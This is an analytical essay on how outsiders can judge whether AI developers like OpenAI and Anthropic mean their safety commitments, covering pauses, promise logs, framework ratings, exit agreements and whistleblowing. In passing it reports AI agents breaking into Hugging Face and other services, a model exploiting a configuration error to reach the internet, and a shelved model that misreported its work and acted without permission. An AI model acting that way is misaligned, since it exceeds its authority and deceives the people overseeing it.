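OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. Its president, Greg Brockman, said publicly in November that it expected to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. The more detailed reports rely on unnamed sources, and they conflict on whether OpenAI has completed a funding round. Citing the Financial Times, Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) says that OpenAI filed in June, had hoped to list in 2026 and now aims for the first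 half of 2027. It also says that OpenAI was struggling to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after seeking $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more in September. CNBC's sources said that OpenAI had completed the round by raising $15 billion at the lower valuation, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

OpenAI would probably find a long pause harder to afford than Anthropic would, because it depends more on new investment. Interfax-Ukraine reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, before $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares. Together these match Exame's figure of about $13.5 billion. Anthropic's equivalent loss was $567 million. OpenAI's revenue for the quarter was about $10 billion. The figure of $50 billion a year, which a single source gave to Reuters, is a projection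 of a recent rate of sales over twelve months.

The large sums involved raise both the cost of holding back a model and the value of a reputation for safety. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic tells investors a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. Even a shareholder who cared only about money would therefore want Anthropic to take some care.

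It is therefore hard to learn much about companies' motives from what they say around a listing. Anthropic spent 93 of the S-1's 335 pages on risks, including risks to humanity's existence. US law requires companies to disclose risks, and a self-interested company that believed a disaster was possible would mention it to protect itself from lawsuits, so the disclosure is little evidence of unusual candour. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He gave up nothing by promising this that day, so the promise is little evidence of his motives until keeping it requires a large sacrifice. Mowshowitz thinks that in the S-1 Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Investors and the public want to hear different things, so a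 company that addresses both has a reason to vary its emphasis whatever its motives are.

### The pauses and the shelved model

In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also estimates that its monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. Those are real costs, but OpenAI gives no total in dollars.

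The pause was also limited. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed work on Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities, but said it would eventually release it. OpenAI did release Astra, and one of Reuters' sources said the company later told investors that the launch had accelerated its growth. OpenAI seems to have only delayed its income from Astra.

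It is harder to say whether anyone forced the pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the government that it would delay Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also insisted its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack. But its agents had just broken into Hugging Face and four other services, and American lawmakers were calling for action, with Rep. Ted Lieu's office publicising a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits or a harsher law, so a self-interested developer might well have paused for two weeks too.

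OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October after fixing flaws in its defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic also paused some training after its agents acted against instructions, according to Fortune (2026). These pauses are evidence against the most cynical view, that the companies would train at full speed whatever happened. They don't show that either company would accept a large loss for safety, because both were repairing systems that had just failed.

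OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to release the model within days or weeks. It was better than GPT-6 Astra at writing and finishing demanding tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authorisation, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

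The timing gave OpenAI more to lose from the decision. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models, and it was seeking $30 billion from investors that same month. Jain presented the decision as the company's own.

However, a model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and business customers would not want it. OpenAI could go on selling GPT-6 Astra, and it expected its future models to be more capable than the one it had shelved. An incident in October might have cost it more than the model would have earned. A prudent company with no special concern for humanity could therefore have made the same choice, although a greedier one might have released the model and promised to fix it later. The decision is modest evidence in OpenAI's favour. It would have been stronger evidence if the model had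 worked well for paying customers and endangered only other people, because OpenAI would then have had less commercial reason to hold it back.

### Refused contracts and lobbying

A company that turns down a contract on principle loses money, and a competitor may take the contract. In 2026 Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over the military use of its models. The government was pushing Anthropic to be less restrictive, so Anthropic resisted by choice. This makes the dispute better evidence of its motives than a pause that lawmakers were demanding.

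The direct cost may still have been small. A $200 million contract, for example, would be 0.6 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. But a dispute with the government can cost far more than the contract, and Anthropic listed this one among the risks to investors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The dispute could also have affected the share price. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Axios suggested in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that this status could lead some investors to value the shares less, particularly if events like the Pentagon dispute drew attention to it.

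Anthropic presumably also gained some admirers among its staff and customers, so *b* is as uncertain as *c*. The dispute is reasonable evidence that Anthropic will accept some risk for a principle about how others use its models. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would stop training a profitable model of its own, which would cost more and involve a different principle.

Lobbying for safety rules usually costs a developer much less than it appears to. If a rule would cost a developer 10 but has only a 5 per cent chance of becoming law, the expected cost of supporting it is 0.5. A self-interested developer would therefore support it for any gain in reputation worth more than 0.5. If the rule would hurt its rivals more, the developer might support it even with no gain in reputation.

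Days after filing its draft listing documents in June, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports this alongside the old accusation of "doom marketing". The suggestion is weak evidence of sincerity. Slower development could reduce the value of the shares that Anthropic was about to sell, but the conditions made it unlikely that the company would have to slow down soon, and its rivals would have had to slow down with it.

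Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. OpenAI likewise says it wants rules for the entire industry, not one company. This position doesn't distinguish sincere developers from self-interested ones. A sincere developer could take it because it thinks slowing down alone would achieve nothing, and a self-interested one because it doesn't want to lose its place.

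Support for a rule is better evidence of sincerity if the rule is likely to pass and would hurt the developer more than its competitors, as when the leading company backs a speed limit on only the most advanced models. Opposition is also ambiguous, because a sincere developer may think a bill is badly drafted. A company reveals more about its motives when its lobbyists work privately to remove a requirement that its chief executive has praised in public.

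## Checking promises against conduct

On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe. Suppose it releases a model in 2028 after one hurried month of testing. Critics will say he broke his word, and he can reply that the testing needed only a month. Nobody could settle the argument, because he named no test, no deadline and no outsider to decide.

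An outsider can check a promise only if it is specific enough to count as a commitment. Checking takes more patience than expertise, because much of the work is recording what a company says, before anyone knows what it will do.

### Keeping a promise log

A promise log has one entry for each promise. On the day a company makes the promise, the outsider records its exact words, the date, what would count as keeping it, the deadline, and who may change the promise. The outsider later adds what the company did and how it explained itself.

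Exact words matter because a company can weaken a promise by changing very few of them, and a paraphrase can miss the change. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the older version, the company wrote that its case for a model's safety "will be updated" as it learned more about the threats. In the newer one, it wrote that the case "may be updated if deemed necessary".

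It is best to decide what would count as keeping a promise before anyone knows the outcome, because afterwards each side tends to choose the reading that suits it, and memories are unreliable. After Anthropic dropped a well-known promise in February 2026, Yudkowsky said he had never believed in it. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* raised the possibility of hindsight bias. A dated note from 2023 recording Yudkowsky's view of the promise would have settled the question.

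A company that makes a promise can usually change it. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every twelve minutes, on average, in the first nine months of 2026. Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

### Five possible outcomes

Each entry eventually falls under one of five headings: kept, broken, unverifiable, revised before it became costly, or revised when it became costly.

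A kept promise is evidence of good motives only if keeping it required a sacrifice. In 2023, for example, AI companies promised the White House that they would report what their models can do. All of them did, but they already had a commercial reason to.

A broken promise is evidence that a company is unreliable, but the cause could be bad faith, carelessness or a lack of staff. Around the time of a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve did, but Stelling and colleagues found that six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. xAI published one, but despite a commitment to share test results, it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them.

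A company that reports its own lapses deserves some credit. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Along with this admission, it loosened the rule by extending the interval to six months.

If outsiders can't find out what a company did, they can't check whether it kept its promise, and they learn little about its motives. Silence counts slightly against a company that could publish the evidence without harming its security or business.

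A company that revises a promise before it becomes hard to keep may simply have learned something. Suppose it discovers, two years before any of its models could pass its test for hacking ability, that the test is out of date. It gains little by rewriting the rule at that point, so there is no particular reason to doubt its explanation.

Revising a promise when it becomes hard to keep supports the worry about motives more directly than any other outcome. xAI's draft framework, for example, included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. The timing looks bad, though xAI could fairly say that a draft is not a promise.

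Still, a sincere company may discover what is wrong with a promise only when it tries to keep it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 per cent of sincere companies and 90 per cent of self-interested ones would drop a promise once it became costly. An outsider who started with even odds and then saw a company drop such a promise should think it about 69 per cent likely that the company is self-interested, which is a substantial change but leaves plenty of room for doubt. It helps to ask whether the company could have foreseen its reasons when it made the promise, and whether it ever makes its promises stricter, as honest learning should sometimes lead it to do.

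### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, mark AI-generated images and sound, and report on safety.

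In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They searched public documents up to the end of 2024 for each company. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

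The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give this average as 22.9 per cent in one place, but only the lower figure fits their account of the individual companies.

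These scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. Wang and colleagues gave a point only when a company's own publications showed that it had met an indicator, and they ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. A company that guarded its weights well but kept quiet about it for fear of helping thieves would score zero, while one that published a description of defences it never built could get full marks. Wang and colleagues think it is fair to judge public promises by public evidence, but they acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything.

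Companies could also score well without doing much. The average score for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92 per cent, partly because companies that make no such models got full credit. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also do not show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were simply closer to the commitments.

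### Ratings of safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI rated the promises themselves, scoring the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Commitments worded "we will" scored higher than those worded "we may consider".

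Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 per cent and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, with 24 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues disclose, however, that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. A company could score 54 per cent by copying the strongest promise found in any existing framework on each criterion, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

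Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | Disclosure on the 2023 commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two columns use different scales, so the gap between their percentages means little, and the order of the companies is more informative. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on frameworks because it describes possible attacks and its monitoring in more detail. But AI Lab Watch, a project that rates companies on a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

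Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well on its framework and then ignore it. Their score for Anthropic is also based on the May 2025 version of its framework, which the company has since replaced.

Ratings of this kind are useful alongside a log because a log alone favours companies that make vague promises. Most of the companies say they "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing, or will take them "as appropriate", and it is hard to imagine conduct that would break such a promise. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make an attack possible, so a dangerous model might not count if a rival had already released a similar one.

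A log also makes developers that promise nothing look better than they should. At the time of Stelling and colleagues' study, Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework, so they had no promises of this kind to break. Anthropic has made many promises and has a list of lapses, so anyone who only counted broken promises would trust DeepSeek more than Anthropic. To correct for this, the log should also include missing promises. For example, G42 and Anthropic both commit to an outside review of their compliance about once a year. Other developers could presumably make the same commitment, so it is worth recording which ones have not.

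### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models with more dangerous abilities would need stronger protections. Level 2 covered the models of the time, and level 3 covered models that could, for instance, substantially increase the risk of someone causing a catastrophe.

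Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. In its announcement, Anthropic said more softly that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in that case. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

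The promise had a trigger instead of a deadline, and Anthropic could change it. It also had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how that exception changed. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor recklessly heading for a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, it could do so if another developer reached a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

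Anthropic kept a promise at some expense in May 2025 when it activated its level 3 protections, including filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. But earlier that month it had narrowed the level 3 security standard, which would no longer cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision and listed it publicly. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that month was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. The change belongs under "revised when it became costly", because Anthropic would soon have to meet the standard.

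Anthropic had also promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In March 2025 it described some of the abilities that would require stronger protections, but in February 2026 it still called the higher levels "largely undefined". Whether it kept this promise depends on whether defining a level includes specifying the protections, so an outsider should decide in advance what counts as a definition.

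On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so its warnings didn't persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to achieve the protections for higher levels. The research organisation RAND had said this of the highest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers.

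These reasons stem from the collective action problem, in which a careful developer that stops alone merely falls behind. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause.

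Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. It also published a list of safety goals, which it said were not "hard commitments".

Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and had changed its requirements "somewhat when inconvenient". Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. But he conceded that people could easily get the impression that it was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's piece said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

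The dates make it harder to accept that Anthropic revised its promise before keeping it became burdensome. Its defenders could argue this because the company says it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels. But on 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. No pause was due yet, but the old policy was close to becoming burdensome.

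Anthropic could also have foreseen the collective action problem in 2023. It wrote in a footnote to the first policy that other companies' dangerous models would not justify its own models being dangerous, because that reasoning could lead to a "race to the bottom". The company may have sincerely changed its mind after watching governments do little for two years, but it had received credit for the stronger promise during that time.

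Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they think it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it wouldn't follow. They had never thought a pause likely. They also name less demanding promises that Anthropic could have made, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models. The collective action problem doesn't explain why those are missing, since Anthropic could keep them without falling far behind its competitors.

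The episode is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic won't unilaterally accept a very large loss to keep a promise. It is weaker evidence about whether the company cares about safety, because a sincere developer that thought pausing alone was useless would also have dropped the pledge. Anthropic explained the change at length, which xAI did not do when it removed its thresholds. Anthropic has since made at least one stricter revision. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The same month it announced that it had met two of its new safety goals, but these were to launch some research projects and to finish an internal report, so meeting them shows little about its motives.

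### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised that over the next four years the effort would get 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured.

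OpenAI's commitment was less precise than the 20 per cent figure made it sound. Twenty per cent of the computing power secured by July 2023 is a fixed amount, and would be only 2 per cent of OpenAI's total if that total grew tenfold. OpenAI also didn't say whether it would provide equal shares each year or leave most of it until the end. It could have avoided the ambiguity by promising a certain number of chip-hours each quarter and publishing how many the team used.

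Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also accused OpenAI of letting safety "take a back seat to shiny products" (Nolan, 2025, *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never come close to receiving the promised 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do, but his reply did not explain the shortfall.

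OpenAI probably broke its promise. The promise literally runs until July 2027, and OpenAI said in 2024 that other teams would continue the work, but a promise to fund a four-year effort means little if the company disbands the team in the first year. We can't be certain, because the evidence comes from people who wanted more computing power and there are no published accounts to check it against.

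If the reports are right, this reflects worse on OpenAI's motives than the change of policy does on Anthropic's. OpenAI could have kept the promise without any cooperation from its rivals, and it didn't announce or explain a revision. The computing power was valuable for products, so the promise conflicted with the company's commercial interests, and how a company handles such a conflict is evidence of its motives. Personal conflict may also have played a part, since Sutskever had supported the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023.

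### The promises of September 2026

When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, it said it would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It fixed flaws before resuming, but outsiders can't check whether it met its condition, because the condition was its own confidence.

Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged that month to admit embedded evaluators. METR had relevant experience from spending 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that visit must have begun before Amodei's essay of 12 September, so it can't by itself show that the company kept the new promise.

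On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reports that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

Outsiders can partly check whether companies keep to the accord. They can see whether a company has named an auditor and set up a committee, but both steps are easy, and a self-interested company would take them for its reputation. It is much harder to see whether the auditor can examine what matters, or whether the company changes its plans after a bad report.

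The 2023 commitments had the same weakness, because the White House created no way to monitor them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, listing what they did to meet each one and which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise. For the accord, that would mean a report from each of the six companies by the end of March 2027.

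## Looking for disagreement inside the organisation

People familiar with OpenAI's superalignment team revealed that it was short of computing power. Employees see the test results, budgets and arguments that a company leaves out of its reports, and they can compare its leaders' public statements with what those leaders say in meetings.

An outsider using this evidence should work out who would know about the matter, whether they are free to speak, and what they could lose by speaking or by staying. Comparing people who left with people who stayed also helps, because the two groups tend to have different biases.

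### Who would know, and what they disagree about

The people who ran a safety test are the ones to listen to about whether the company rushed it. Only the directors and a handful of senior executives are likely to know whether a chief executive misleads the board. A famous scientist in another department may know no more about either than a well-informed journalist.

Insiders can disagree with their leaders about facts, such as how likely a model is to escape control, or about strategy, such as whether to keep building models that everyone there thinks are dangerous. They can also believe that the leaders are dishonest with the staff, the directors or the public. Even a sincere company will have plenty of arguments about facts and strategy, so you can learn little about its motives from them. Only an accusation of dishonesty bears directly on motive, because leaders who put the stated goal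 first would have less to hide.

Rosie Campbell's departure from OpenAI, for example, was mostly about strategy. She worked on a team that prepared for the risks of human-level AI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she testified that the company had shifted its focus from research towards products. In late 2024 OpenAI told her that it was dissolving her team, and she left because she saw no other job there that would let her do the same work. She thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that work. She may be right, but sincere leaders could have believed that other teams would do it just as well.

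### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Research on fraud gives some idea of how often insiders speak up. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; published in the Journal of Finance in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to find out who first brought each of 216 alleged frauds to light.

They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed against companies between 1996 and 2004. They kept only suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed those that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. For each remaining case they read about 800 news articles. A year later they classified all the cases again without looking at their first answers. Nearly all the companies settled without admitting anything, so some may have been wrongly accused.

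In 64 cases the company's own management or board revealed the problem. Somebody else did so in the other 152:

| Who first revealed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers (investors who bet on a falling share price) | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other government bodies | 20 | 13.2% |
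| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |

Employees exposed more of the frauds than any other group, but still only about one in six. Dyck and colleagues think that hardly any fraud can happen without several employees knowing. If so, people inside most of these companies knew and said nothing before an outsider did. Some may have secretly tipped off a journalist, which would make the employees' true share higher.

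More than a third of the employees who spoke up hid their identity. Of those who gave their names, 82 per cent said that the company had fired them, forced them to quit or significantly changed their duties. All of these employees had decided that speaking up was worth it, so those who kept quiet may have expected even worse.

Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees revealed fraud. Under an American law, people who expose fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. In health care, where the government is a big customer, employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Heavier regulation and flatter hierarchies did not explain the gap.

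The study applies only partly to AI companies. Its basic point, that employees learn things in their normal work that outsiders would have to dig for, should still hold. Employees may matter even more in AI, because short sellers and analysts mostly study companies with listed shares, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had any until November 2026.

But a fraud is an illegal act that has already happened, and it usually leaves false figures behind. The worry about an AI company's motives is partly about what it would do in future, which no leaked document can settle. The sample also contains only discovered frauds, so the 17 per cent is the employees' share of discoveries. The chance that an employee who knows of wrongdoing will report it could be much lower.

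### Why silence is weak evidence

Suppose 20 employees would know if their company were misleading the public about safety, and each has a 2 per cent chance of saying so publicly. The chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67 per cent. An outsider who started with even odds that the company was misleading people, and then heard nothing, should still think it 40 per cent likely (assuming nobody at an honest company would make the accusation). If each employee had a 20 per cent chance of speaking, the same silence would lower that figure to about 1 per cent.

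Silence is therefore reassuring only if people could easily have spoken. The calculation overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats the 20 employees as independent. A contract, or a frightening example of what happens to people who speak up, can silence all of them at once.

Shares in the company are a large part of the problem. Employees usually earn them over several years and lose any they haven't yet earned if they leave. In the health care cases, people received money for speaking, whereas an AI researcher who damages her employer's reputation makes her own shares less valuable.

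Companies also hire selectively. Someone who thinks building frontier models is wrong is unlikely to apply to Anthropic, and people who come to think so tend to leave. The remaining staff may agree with their leaders because of this sorting, even if the leaders are mistaken.

Finally, employees are loyal to their colleagues and often to the mission. A safety researcher may believe that a public complaint would only help a more reckless rival, or that she can do more good by keeping her influence inside. Ilya Sutskever worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before he acted in November 2023, and the public heard nothing about it until then.

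### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the exit agreement, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. This is an unusually clear costly signal, because he also could not count on public credit when hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew about the agreements. His refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said, though it doesn't show that his forecasts about AI are correct.

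Altman replied that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. He may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and released them from the agreements except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Kokotajlo did not have to give up his shares.

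The affair showed that many former OpenAI employees had been risking a fortune if they complained, so their silence before May 2024 was poor evidence that they had few complaints. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements with some departing employees. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said that the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Outsiders should therefore ask each company to publish its standard exit terms and, if it refuses, give no weight to its former employees' silence.

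In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that bar criticism over risks, to let staff report dangers anonymously and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

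### What the law protects

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them much, because those laws mainly cover illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting that the company has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Contracts may not prevent such reports. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

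The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who overhears something may fall outside it. It applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but not to disclosures to a newspaper or on social media.

California also protects employees in general when they report a violation of the law, and the European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower rules to breaches of the act. Since Anthropic is now a listed company, its staff also have federal protection if they report that it has deceived investors. Congress introduced these federal protections in 2002, and Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that they affected whether employees exposed fraud, although the data ended only two years later.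 Rewards seemed to work much better, but SB-53 does not offer any.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors who made the decision were Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They gave the public almost no details. Much of what is now known comes from testimony in the spring of 2026, in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission.

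Toner testified that the process leading to Altman's dismissal began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her. She attributed it to a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than to a single cause. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). He had spent months gathering evidence, and called the dismissal a "Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt.

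McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe their chief executive. The Mendocino Voice reports that she also described a toxic culture in which other people copied his dishonesty. Shivon Zilis, another former director, recalled that the board was extremely concerned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling the directors first. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her evidence needs more caution than the others'.

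Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took over as temporary chief executive. She testified that Altman told different people opposite things, undermined her and at times deceived her. But she had wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her fear of the company "completely blowing up".

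The company came close to collapse. Brockman resigned, and McCauley heard that he and Altman were calling employees to tell them about an "evil coup". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, prepared to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied in court that he had demanded Altman's return and said he was trying to stabilise OpenAI. Most of the staff threatened to leave. Sutskever testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

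Altman rejected the accusations under oath. He called himself honest and trustworthy, attributed the conflict to misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Frances Wang, 2026) also reports that he called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations. When Musk's lawyer told him that business associates had called him a liar, he answered that he had heard people say that, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). In March 2024, a law firm investigating for OpenAI's new board had concluded that the old directors acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

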